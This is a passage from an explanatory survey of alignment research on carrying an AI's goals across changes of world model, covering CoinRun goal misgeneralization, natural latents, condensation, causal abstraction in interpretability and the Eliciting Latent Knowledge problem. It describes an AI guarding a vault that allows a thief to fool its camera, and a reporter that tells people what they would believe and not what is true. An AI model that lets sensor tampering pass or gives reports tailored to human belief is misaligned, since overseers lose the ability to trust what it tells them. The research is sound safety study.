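The video game CoinRun has become the usual test of this ambiguity. A character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. They did this less often when the researchers had placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels.

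Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the result and found that a little variety in the training data helped a lot. An agent whose training coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. The difficult case is when the labelled data contain no variety.

Aligned AI, a company that Armstrong co-founded, took up that case. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* for 200 million steps with the coin always on the right. Their system, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at a picture typical of each candidate and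 chose the coin. That agent practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The researchers tested on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Random mixture of rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

Careless running to the right already collects most coins, so the agents are best judged by their margin over the top row, which is 3.63 percentage points for the standard agent and 16.20 for the best one. The paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun problem is too strong. The best agent still missed the coin in over a quarter of the levels, and the paper gives no score for an agent trained on the true reward there, so it's hard to tell how much better an agent could have done. The best agent, unlike the standard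 one, had also practised on the new levels. A fairer comparison would have been with an agent that practised on those levels but was rewarded for reaching the right-hand end.

### Training networks to disagree

Other researchers developed ways to generate candidates for ordinary classifiers. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train one network with several outputs, called heads. Training makes every head fit the labelled data while pushing the heads' predictions on new, unlabelled data towards statistical independence. The researchers then use a small number of new labels to choose the best head. In tests on celebrity photographs, where two attributes always occurred together in training, their method (DivDis) beat earlier ones in all but one setting.

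Lee and colleagues also calculated how many labels the choice requires. To pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ²

labels on randomly chosen new inputs, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next. For two heads and 95% confidence, this is about 35 labels if the error rates differ by 0.5, and about 880 if they differ by 0.1. Choosing the inputs can make this much cheaper. If one of two heads is exactly right, a single label on an input where they disagree settles the matter, much like the one human choice in CoinRun.

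In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar method, D-BAT, which makes models disagree as much as possible on the new data. A later paper, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, reports that these methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) presents a method that needs no separate set of unlabelled data.

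*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the sensitivity to the mix rate, the fraction of new inputs on which the candidate concepts differ. DivDis works best when the mix rate is about 50%, and D-BAT when it is 100%. If red eggs and blue cubes make up only a tenth of the new objects, both methods push the heads to disagree about ordinary objects too.

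The 2025 version of ACE needs only a lower limit on the mix rate. Suppose there are 1,000 new images and the limit is 0.1. The program finds the 50 images on which the first head comes closest to outputting 0 and the second 1, and the 50 on which they come closest to the reverse. It trains the heads to give those outputs with more confidence, ignores the other images, and repeats. In practice the limit rises gradually from zero.

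Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets at mix rates from 0.1 to 1. With its limit set to 0.1, ACE did best when the true rate was 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With the limit at 0.5, it did best at rates of 0.5 and above and poorly at lower rates. ACE therefore also depends on a reasonable guess about the new data. They used the true labels to match heads with concepts, so the scores measure how well the heads captured both concepts, not whether the program could identify which one people wanted.

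They also tried ACE on measurement tampering, where a language model has to tell a real success from one that appears only in altered sensor readings. ACE was competitive with other methods without access to the untrusted measurements. This task is closer than CoinRun to the problem of distinguishing happy people from videos of happy people, though the paper calls it an early application.

### Unfamiliar inputs and new features

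Koen Holtman, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, objected that Armstrong had merged two different problems. Suppose a classifier learns from pictures of black cats and white dogs and is then shown a white cat. The picture is unlike anything in its training, but the classifier's features (the possible pictures and the two labels) haven't changed. Holtman would reserve "splintering" mainly for changes that a learning system makes to its own features. He said that in most deep neural networks, the set of features never changes and learning only adjusts the parameters.

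Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one problem might apply to the other. Holtman replied that it matters for prevention. Designers can deal with unfamiliar inputs by changing the agent's surroundings or detecting when those surroundings become unusual, but they have to alter the learning system to prevent a dangerous change of features. He agreed that once something has gone wrong, the remedies are much the same, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong was more interested in what an agent could do for itself. In the AXRP interview, he placed all these cases on a continuum, from whether a repainted car is still a car to a change of ontology.

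The formalism can describe that continuum, but the experiments cover only the part near the car. In CoinRun, the coin and the right-hand wall are both visible before and after the change, and the agent has to find out which one mattered. De Blanc's temperature agent has a different problem, because the atoms in its formula may be missing from its new model. None of the experiments requires a system to replace its features and then carry its reward over to the new ones.

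Holtman advised defining rewards only over sensor readings and motor commands, and keeping those features in every later model. Such a reward can't splinter, but like AIXI's, it concerns the agent's inputs and outputs rather than the world beyond them.

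## When a concept is guaranteed a counterpart in another model

In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell proved that some concepts, which they call natural latents, must have a counterpart in a new model, under fairly weak assumptions about that model. De Blanc's method searches for a map between two models, and Armstrong's definitions start with a map. Neither shows in advance whether a concept will have a counterpart in a model that nobody has built yet.

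In practice, minds seem to share many concepts, even though, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued, two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Researchers also find recognizable human concepts inside neural networks. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on it. One aim of this work is to find the part of an AI that functions as a utility function and replace it with the user's values, expressed in concepts the AI already has.

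### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observables, X₁ and X₂. Their models give the same probability to every combination of values, but they may use entirely different latent variables. A latent Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Someone who knows Λ then learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. A latent is redundant if each observable alone is enough to work it out, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

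Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed molecular states of two small, well-separated parts of the gas. Temperature is redundant because each part contains enough molecules to determine the temperature from its state almost exactly. Temperature also mediates, because fast molecules in one part are a sign of fast molecules in the other only through the temperature they share. Collisions have scrambled any other connection between the two parts.

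Other variables have only one of the two properties. The complete state of the first part mediates, but nobody could work it out from the second part. Whether the gas is warmer than 20 °C is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because if Alice knows only this, she can still learn a lot about one part from the other.

### Why a natural latent carries over

The main theorem is that any mediator M determines any redundant latent R. The proof by Wentworth and Lorell uses diagrams that also track errors, but the exact case can be proved in a few steps.

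1. Fix a value of M. Because M mediates, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are therefore independent too, since each depends on only one observable.
3. They are also always equal, because both are R.
4. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. If each were "hot" half the time and "cold" half the time, they would disagree half the time.
5. So R has just one value for each value of M, which means that R is a function of M.

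Suppose Alice's latent A is natural and Bob's latent B mediates. Since A is redundant, B determines it, so A = g(B) for some function g. If Alice has the old model and Bob the new one, g serves as de Blanc's φ for this concept, and a goal about temperature could carry over unchanged. If B is also natural, each latent determines the other, so they carry the same information under different labels. This match concerns only prediction and doesn't show that the two latents would respond alike if someone intervened on the gas.

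Conversely, a mediating latent has a guaranteed counterpart only if it is natural. Alice's guarantee must hold for every mediator Bob might use, including X₁ itself. X₁ counts as a mediator because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. The guarantee therefore requires A to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so A must be a function of X₂ as well. These two requirements define redundancy, and a mediating latent that is also redundant is natural.

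This argument depends on Bob being free to choose an absurd model. Nobody would represent a gas by memorizing every molecule in one corner, and if Bob had to choose a sensible model, a weaker condition might be enough to guarantee a counterpart. Even a concept that isn't natural may have a counterpart in the model Bob actually uses, but Alice can't count on it.

### Two thousand coin flips

Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, where a fair coin flip has one bit. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information the observables still share once M is known. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the largest uncertainty about R that remains after seeing one observable. For two observables, the uncertainty about R that remains once M is known is at most

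ε_med + 2ε_red.

In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails was more common. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, because the two batches are independent once it is known. The median of the first batch is only approximately redundant, because the second batch may have a different majority if the bias is close to one half. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines that median to within about 0.12 bits.

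Wentworth and Lorell leave halving this figure as an exercise. Once the bias is known, the second batch gives no further information about the first, so the bias must be at least as good a guide to the first median as the second batch is. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 0.058 bits. A normal approximation gives about 0.04 bits, so the general bound, before halving, is about three times the actual value here but still small.

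The median isn't a natural latent, since the size of the majority in one batch still helps predict its size in the other. The bias comes closer, but only after rounding, because no batch reveals it exactly. Carol has to round it coarsely enough that both batches give the same value, but finely enough that the rounded value explains the information they share.

Earlier work avoided this trade-off with a weaker definition, the "stochastic" natural latent, which can include randomness that neither observable reveals. Temperature together with the result of an unrelated coin flip would qualify. Bob's latents don't determine the coin flip, so the guarantee is also weaker. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that a stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one with comparable errors, but the proof had a fatal flaw. *Redux* presented a new proof in August 2026. The September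 2025 theorem didn't depend on either proof, although the flaw left it less clear how widely the theorem applied. A commenter on the new proof noted that the deterministic latent must be allowed to mediate somewhat worse than the stochastic one, because otherwise there is no limit on how many times larger its redundancy error may be.

### What the two agents must agree on

The theorem can apply during an ontological crisis even though the agent's new model usually makes different predictions from the old one, because Alice and Bob have to agree only about X₁ and X₂. For de Blanc's temperature agent, X₁ and X₂ can't be the molecular states from the gas example, because the quantum model describes those differently. The readings of two accurate thermometers at opposite ends of the room would work better. Classical and quantum physics predict almost the same readings, and temperature is approximately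 natural over them. Any quantum model whose latents explain the connection between the readings must therefore determine the temperature, even if the model contains no atoms.

The guarantee can fail when two agents' predictions are only nearly the same. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a message of one million bits. One agent is nearly certain that the output copies the input, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, in which case the output is random. The other agent is nearly certain that the channel is broken and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to it working. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used. Yet the whole message is approximately a natural latent for the first agent, while a constant that carries no information is approximately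 one for the second, so the latents differ by a million bits even though the errors in both approximations are under a billionth of a bit.

Some readers thought it was right that a small amount of evidence could change a model's concepts. A single experiment can settle a dispute about how the brain works and completely change researchers' concepts, even though its result takes few bits to state. This may describe scientific change well, but it means the guarantee can fail when such a result overturns a theory. Another reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses apart and find a separate latent for each.

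A partial repair constructs the latent by redrawing each observable at random from its probabilities given the others. In the channel example, the two agents' redrawn latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the message. A later bound extends this to other cases, but the bound weakens as the number of observables grows.

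The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to divide the data into observables in the same way, but it doesn't supply the division. Suppose they roll a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. If they treat each roll as a separate observable, the bias isn't redundant, because one roll reveals very little about it. If they treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another, the bias is approximately natural. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture observables as separate in space or time, which seems a reasonable common starting point for a person and a machine in the same surroundings.

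### Concepts that fall outside the guarantee

Exact natural latents are rare. Two sensors that agree 90% of the time don't have one, because only a constant can be determined with certainty from either sensor alone, and a constant doesn't explain why they usually agree. Some pairs of observables don't have even an approximate natural latent.

The happy neighbour from the pointers problem shows that whether a concept is natural depends on the evidence for it. A single smile raised the probability that he was happy to only 0.82, so his happiness isn't natural over two smiles. If his mood stayed the same for weeks and affected hundreds of smiles, either half of them would be enough to infer it almost perfectly, so it could be natural. A passing feeling that he hides from everyone would leave no such evidence, but someone who cares about him may care about that too. The customer who paid for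 names on a plaque has a similar problem, because a missing name makes a difference in only one place. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) presents natural latents as a tool for the pointers problem, but claims a match between human and machine concepts only "in at least some cases".

Even when a translation must exist, it may be hard to find, because the theorem guarantees only that the information is present, not that it is easy to extract. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but nobody knows a quick way to recover them on an ordinary computer. Bob's latents could contain the temperature in a form that is just as hard to extract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

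They also give reasons to expect that many systems will represent natural latents directly. Any other mediator must contain at least as much information as the natural one, so using the natural one helps a system with limited capacity to pass information between its parts. A natural latent also contains everything that is redundant across the observables, which is useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. These are plausible arguments for the natural abstraction hypothesis, but they are not part of the theorem. The theorem still holds if Bob memorizes the details of one corner of the gas.

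### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that covers all the observables. Most models have many concepts, some of which cover more of the data than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, addresses how to organize them.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The clerks aim to organize the notebooks so that they fetch as little text as possible. If two answers use the same mathematics, that mathematics should be in one notebook tagged with both questions, not copied into two.

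In Eisenstat's mathematics, the questions are observables, the notebooks are latent variables, and the tags give each latent's scope, the set of observables it helps to reconstruct. The cost of a set of questions S is the sum of

H(latent | all latents of wider scope)

over every latent whose scope overlaps S, where H is entropy. This cost can never be lower than the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every possible S.

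An example in Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026) uses three words. A fair coin flip determines whether the topic is animals or tools, and each word is then one of two equally likely words from that topic. This gives four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The table compares three ways to store this information.

| How the topic is stored | Cost of word 1 | Cost of words 1 and 2 | Cost of all three |
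| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separately with each word | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Once for words 2 and 3, again with word 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Once, for all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last row is a perfect condensation. The topic is also an exact natural latent, because any one word reveals it and the words are independent once it is known. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that any natural latent can be turned into a condensation with about double the error. Conversely, a good condensation contains many natural latents, each covering a different group of observables. In their example, 36 points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A cluster's position covers the points in that cluster, a group's position covers the points in that group, and the clusters' common shape covers every point.

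Eisenstat proved a correspondence between any two perfect condensations of the same observables. For any scope, the latent with that scope and all those of wider scope in one model together determine the matching group in the other. Single latents need not match one to one, because the models may distribute information differently between levels. An approximate version of the theorem covers imperfect condensations.

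Condensation requires more of Bob than the natural latents theorem does. If he uses word 1 as his mediator between words 1 and 2, the clerk has to fetch all of word 1 to answer a question about word 2, which takes three bits instead of two. Bob's model is therefore a poor condensation, and the agreement theorem guarantees little about it, whereas Alice's guarantee from the natural latents theorem still holds. But condensation covers a whole hierarchy of concepts. Like the natural latents theorem, it assumes that the two agents agree on the observables and their probabilities. Eisenstat calls the observables "given variables" because dividing experience into variables already imposes some concepts on it.

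Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately, and the theory ignores how much computation is required. Demski also finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial. He reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming one correct way to represent the world. But Demski notes that the current mathematics does imply a correct set of latents whenever its conditions hold.

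In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat looks for weaker conditions that more realistic data could meet. One of his examples is a random walk, a path that moves up or down by chance at each step. Suppose one person summarizes a walk of 1,000 steps by its height at step 500, then at steps 250 and 750, and so on. Another person starts with the height at step 480 and divides the walk differently from there. No height in one summary exactly matches a height in the other, but a few heights near step 500 in the second summary are enough to estimate the height at step 500 in the first. If concepts correspond in this way, a goal about one old concept would become a goal about some combination of new ones. Eisenstat doesn't know whether this is the best result possible for the random walk, or how far it generalizes.

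His theory defines a good condensation but gives no algorithm for finding one. Kirchner computed scores for concepts extracted from small language models, including GPT-2. On the opening words of children's stories, a sparse autoencoder, which represents each input with a few active features, scored better than principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation. Principal component analysis scored better on a task where the model had to recognize a repeated word. The theorem predicts that two representations with good scores contain the same concepts. Kirchner did not test this, but suggested doing so by training two autoencoders from different random starts.

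## Causal abstraction between levels of description

A goal has to guide action, so besides being able to compute an old concept from its new model, an agent needs to know whether acting on that concept still has the effects the old model predicted. Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed and a coarse causal model in which interventions in both give matching results. Natural latents concern only prediction, so they don't guarantee that the results of interventions will match.

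### Interventions at two levels

In a structural causal model, each variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables and from outside influences, which may be random. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations alone. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. Removing a bulb sets its variable to "off", and the remaining equations determine whether the room is still light. Each model also has a list of allowed interventions. In this example, people can remove the bulbs but can't block light from the window, because the room has no curtains.

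Suppose a detailed model of a room has two radiators with outputs w₁ and w₂, and the room warms by z = 2w₁ + 2w₂ degrees. A coarse model has only the total output w, with z = 2w. The map τ converts a detailed state to a coarse one by adding the two outputs and keeping z. Setting the radiators to 3 and 1 in the detailed model warms the room by 8 degrees, which τ summarizes as a total of 4 and a rise of 8. Setting the total to 4 in the coarse model also gives a rise of 8. Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention, intervening in the detailed model and then applying τ gives the same probabilities as making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model.

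If a sofa blocks the second radiator, the detailed equation might be z = 3w₁ + w₂. Settings of 3 and 1 then warm the room by 10 degrees, while settings of 1 and 3 warm it by 6. The settings total 4 in both cases, so no equation that uses only the total can give both results.

Rubenstein and colleagues use a second map, ω, to pair detailed interventions with coarse ones. Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed in *Abstracting Causal Models* that the definition of exact transformation is too permissive when ω can be chosen freely. Suppose lamp 2 copies lamp 1 in one model, and the lamps are independent in another. If the only allowed interventions are setting lamp 1 in the first model and setting both lamps to the same value in the second, ω can pair them. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, although they disagree about whether lamp 1 controls lamp 2.

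Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. They also require every coarse state to summarize at least one detailed state. This requirement excludes a coarse model with ghosts if the detailed model has none, because no detailed state would have the summary "the ghosts are happy" unless τ attached those words to something else, such as ceremonies.

### What the condition guarantees about choices

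These definitions are for comparing causal models, and goals play no part in them. But a utility function on the coarse states, u_H, immediately gives one on the detailed states:

u_L(x) = u_H(τ(x)).

This is de Blanc's translation with τ in place of φ. Causal abstraction adds a guarantee about choices, which one can derive in two steps. Let i be an allowed intervention in the detailed model, X the detailed outcome and Y the coarse one. Then

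E[u_L(X) | do(i)] = E[u_H(τ(X)) | do(i)] = E[u_H(Y) | do(ω(i))].

The first step is the definition of u_L, and the second holds because τ(X) and Y have the same probabilities when the two routes agree. Each detailed action is therefore exactly as good as its coarse counterpart, and the best coarse action remains best however the agent carries it out. With two equally good radiators, an agent that wants the room 8 degrees warmer can still aim for a total of 4 and ignore which radiator supplies it.

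The guarantee covers only allowed interventions, and an agent with a better model often finds new ones. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an object above the ground. The detailed model contains its speed, height and mass, and the coarse model contains its kinetic and potential energy. Changing the mass alone changes both energies, by amounts that depend on the speed and height, and no single coarse intervention does that. The coarse model is an abstraction only if one excludes such changes. An agent that learned how to change the mass could still score the result with u_L, because τ gives the energies of any detailed state, but it could no longer use the old model to plan.

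### Total cholesterol

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) describe hypothetical researchers who believe that total cholesterol causes heart disease. The researchers don't know that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes the disease and the other, HDL, prevents it.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
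| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting the total to "medium" has no definite effect on the risk, which is 0.1 if only HDL is high and 0.8 if only LDL is high. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently, so the average risk among people with a medium total is (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8)/0.44 = 0.61. That is a sensible estimate for someone known only to have a medium total, but it doesn't predict what will happen to a patient whose total a doctor has changed.

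Suppose a medical program has the goal of lowering total cholesterol, and a patient has high LDL and high HDL. One drug lowers her LDL and reduces her risk of heart disease from 0.3 to 0.1. Another lowers her HDL and raises the risk to 0.8. Both drugs bring the total down to medium, so u_L rates them equally. The translated goal is well defined but no longer serves its purpose, because people wanted a low total only to avoid heart disease. If they restate the goal as avoiding heart disease, the first drug is the better choice under the detailed model. Making that correction requires knowing that the total was only a means. If people valued a low total for its own sake, the goal would not need restating.

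A randomized trial might not reveal the mistake, because it would report a single effect that depends on the particular diet or drug the researchers used. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, real trials of diets reached opposite conclusions about total cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines consider it less misleading to report the whole range of effects, to assign probabilities to the ways of changing the total, or to answer "can't tell".

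Spirtes and Scheines also consider a version in which the risk of heart disease is 0.1 if both kinds of cholesterol are low, 0.3 if either one is high and 0.8 if both are. Total cholesterol then has a definite effect on heart disease. But high HDL also raises the risk of a second disease from 0.2 to 0.9, so the effect of total cholesterol on that disease depends on which kind one changes. Someone can therefore keep using the concept of total cholesterol only if they care about heart disease and not the second disease.

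### When the levels match only approximately

An old model is rarely exactly right even at its own level, so Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure how far apart the results of the two routes are. They use a distance between coarse states, such as the difference in temperature. The coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error α if this distance is at most α for every allowed intervention in every circumstance. For probabilistic models, they average the distance over circumstances but still take the worst intervention.

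This definition gives a bound on lost utility. Suppose u_H changes by at most K per unit of distance. The coarse model's estimate of any action's utility is then off by at most Kα. The estimate may be Kα too high for the action that looks best and Kα too low for the one that is best, so an agent that relies on the model loses at most 2Kα. If the coarse model is off by at most half a degree and utility changes by at most 3 units per degree, the loss is at most 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 units.

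Some goals have no such K, including the temperature agent's all-or-nothing goal of staying within half a degree of its target. Near the edge of that range, an error of a hundredth of a degree can turn success into complete failure. Beckers and colleagues define another measure that suits this case better, the probability that the two routes differ by at least a chosen amount. If the agent aims for the middle of the range, it mainly needs to know the probability of an error greater than half a degree.

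A coarse action can usually be carried out in many ways, some of them bizarre. Beckers and colleagues give the example of bringing a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. They allow the modeller to weight the ways of carrying out an action by how likely they are, since a heater with a fan will spread the heat fairly evenly. This makes sense for people, who can't choose how the molecules move. It is riskier for a machine that can, because it may have a reason to pick an unlikely method, such as saving fuel. A small average error then doesn't guarantee a small error for the method it picks. If τ computes only the average temperature, u_L also assigns the maximum utility to the half-frozen room.

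### Finding human variables inside a network

Researchers also use causal abstraction to test whether a neural network works the way they think it does. The network is the detailed model, and the coarse model is a short algorithm with variables that people understand. If the method works, researchers could use it to locate the part of an AI's world model that corresponds to something a person values.

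The basic test is an interchange intervention. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied it to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A simpler task shows how it works. A network receives two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The proposed algorithm first computes whether the left pair is equal and whether the right pair is equal, then compares the two answers.

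1. Run the network on the objects A, A, B, C. The left pair is equal and the right pair isn't, so the correct output is "no".
2. Run it on D, E, F, F, where the left pair is unequal, and copy the internal activity that supposedly represents "left pair equal".
3. Run it on A, A, B, C again, but insert the copied activity.

In the algorithm, this swap makes both pairs count as unequal, so the output changes to "yes". If the network's output changes too, the swap counts as a match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that match.

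A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers can't just test one neuron at a time. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search. The method rotates a layer's activity into new coordinates, replaces some of them with values from another input, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation so that as many swaps as possible have the same effect on the output as the corresponding swaps in the causal model. The method found an alignment with 100% accuracy, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended it to Alpaca, a large language model.

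### Maps that can fit almost anything

The definition of causal abstraction does not require maps to be linear, as rotations are. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without a restriction such as linearity, almost any network can be aligned perfectly with almost any algorithm for the same task. They assume that the network solves the task and that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can. They also assume that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

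Since every layer preserves the input, a flexible map can recover the input from a layer's activity and itself calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, the map can set the layer's activity to a pattern that produces the required output. The network's output then matches the algorithm's even if the network never used the variable.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of small language models. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the algorithm's variable was the order of the names. A flexible map aligned the algorithm perfectly even with untrained models, whose weights were random. The largest model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect only once that model was fully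 trained.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. In the matching task, accuracy for one of three algorithms stayed around 50% even with a flexible map. In the task with names, the maps did badly on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training.

A flexible map can appear to find a variable that the AI doesn't have, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to attach a goal to that variable. Suppose designers use such a map to find "the neighbour is happy" inside an AI. The map may have learned to guess the designers' labels from the AI's record of what it has seen, even though nothing in the AI corresponds to happiness. Its guesses could then be worthless in an unfamiliar situation.

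### Restricting the map

Linearity is the most common restriction. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no one had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. But *Parasite Features* (2026) describes linear maps that mislead researchers by connecting causally unrelated features, which together imitate the variable the researchers are looking for. In one grammar task, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

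*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a tighter restriction, allowing only linear maps that cannot enlarge any pattern of activity. This should keep a map from amplifying a faint trace into a strong signal. Beckers and Halpern's strictest definition, constructive abstraction, requires each coarse variable to have its own separate group of detailed ones. This requirement matters for goals because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains, exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network a variable is.

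Researchers could also penalize complicated maps, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept. Researchers had the same dispute about probes, programs trained to read a variable from a network's activity, and never settled it. They can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network for comparison. If the map does equally well there, its success on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the variable.

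Tests on new kinds of cases, such as unseen names, seem most relevant to goals, because an agent needs its goal to apply in situations that its designers didn't anticipate. Sutter and colleagues also think generalization should be central to these analyses. But people can run such tests only on cases where they already know the value of the variable. They can check a map for "happy" on neighbours whose moods they know, but not on a kind of mind that nobody has met.

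## Reading an AI's knowledge and its superhuman concepts in human terms

People most need a map from an AI's internal activity to human concepts when they can't test that map. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) frames this difficulty as the research problem of how to train an AI to report what it knows about events that people can't observe.

### The guarded vault

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, another network learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI carries out the actions with the best score. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. In one of them, a thief might take the diamond and leave a picture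 of it in front of the camera. The footage would look fine, so the AI would have no reason to avoid that sequence.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it could not predict the footage that follows. The designers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train the reporter only on questions that people can answer confidently, such as those about footage from when a weaker AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious.

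Suppose the predictor and the people both reason with networks of variables linked by probabilities. One reporter that fits the training data is the "direct translator", which calculates each human variable from the predictor's variables. The predictor might record what is at every position in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "abroad". The direct translator finds the diamond's position and looks up which description covers it, so it is a learned version of the translation map φ. Another reporter, the "human simulator", takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

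| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief leaves a convincing picture | No | Yes |

Only the last row distinguishes them, and people can't provide reliable training answers for it. If people mislabel some cases, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes.

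The designers could penalize complicated reporters, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only needs definitions of a few concepts. But those definitions get longer as the predictor's ontology moves further from the human one, for example from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so at some point the simulator becomes simpler than the translator. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, although Christiano and colleagues thought a clever choice of training questions might still make it work.

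The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later held a contest for new ideas. One honourable mention in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ between the two. A reporter could also earn that reward by reacting to some irrelevant difference between the worlds.

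### When the AI has no variable for a diamond

People might try to catch the human simulator by improving their own understanding until they could label the hard cases. Christiano and colleagues imagine searching for the change to the human model that would best help people predict the footage. In the worst case, the model that predicts best has no variable for "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted it could predict every pixel but would no longer know how to answer the original question.

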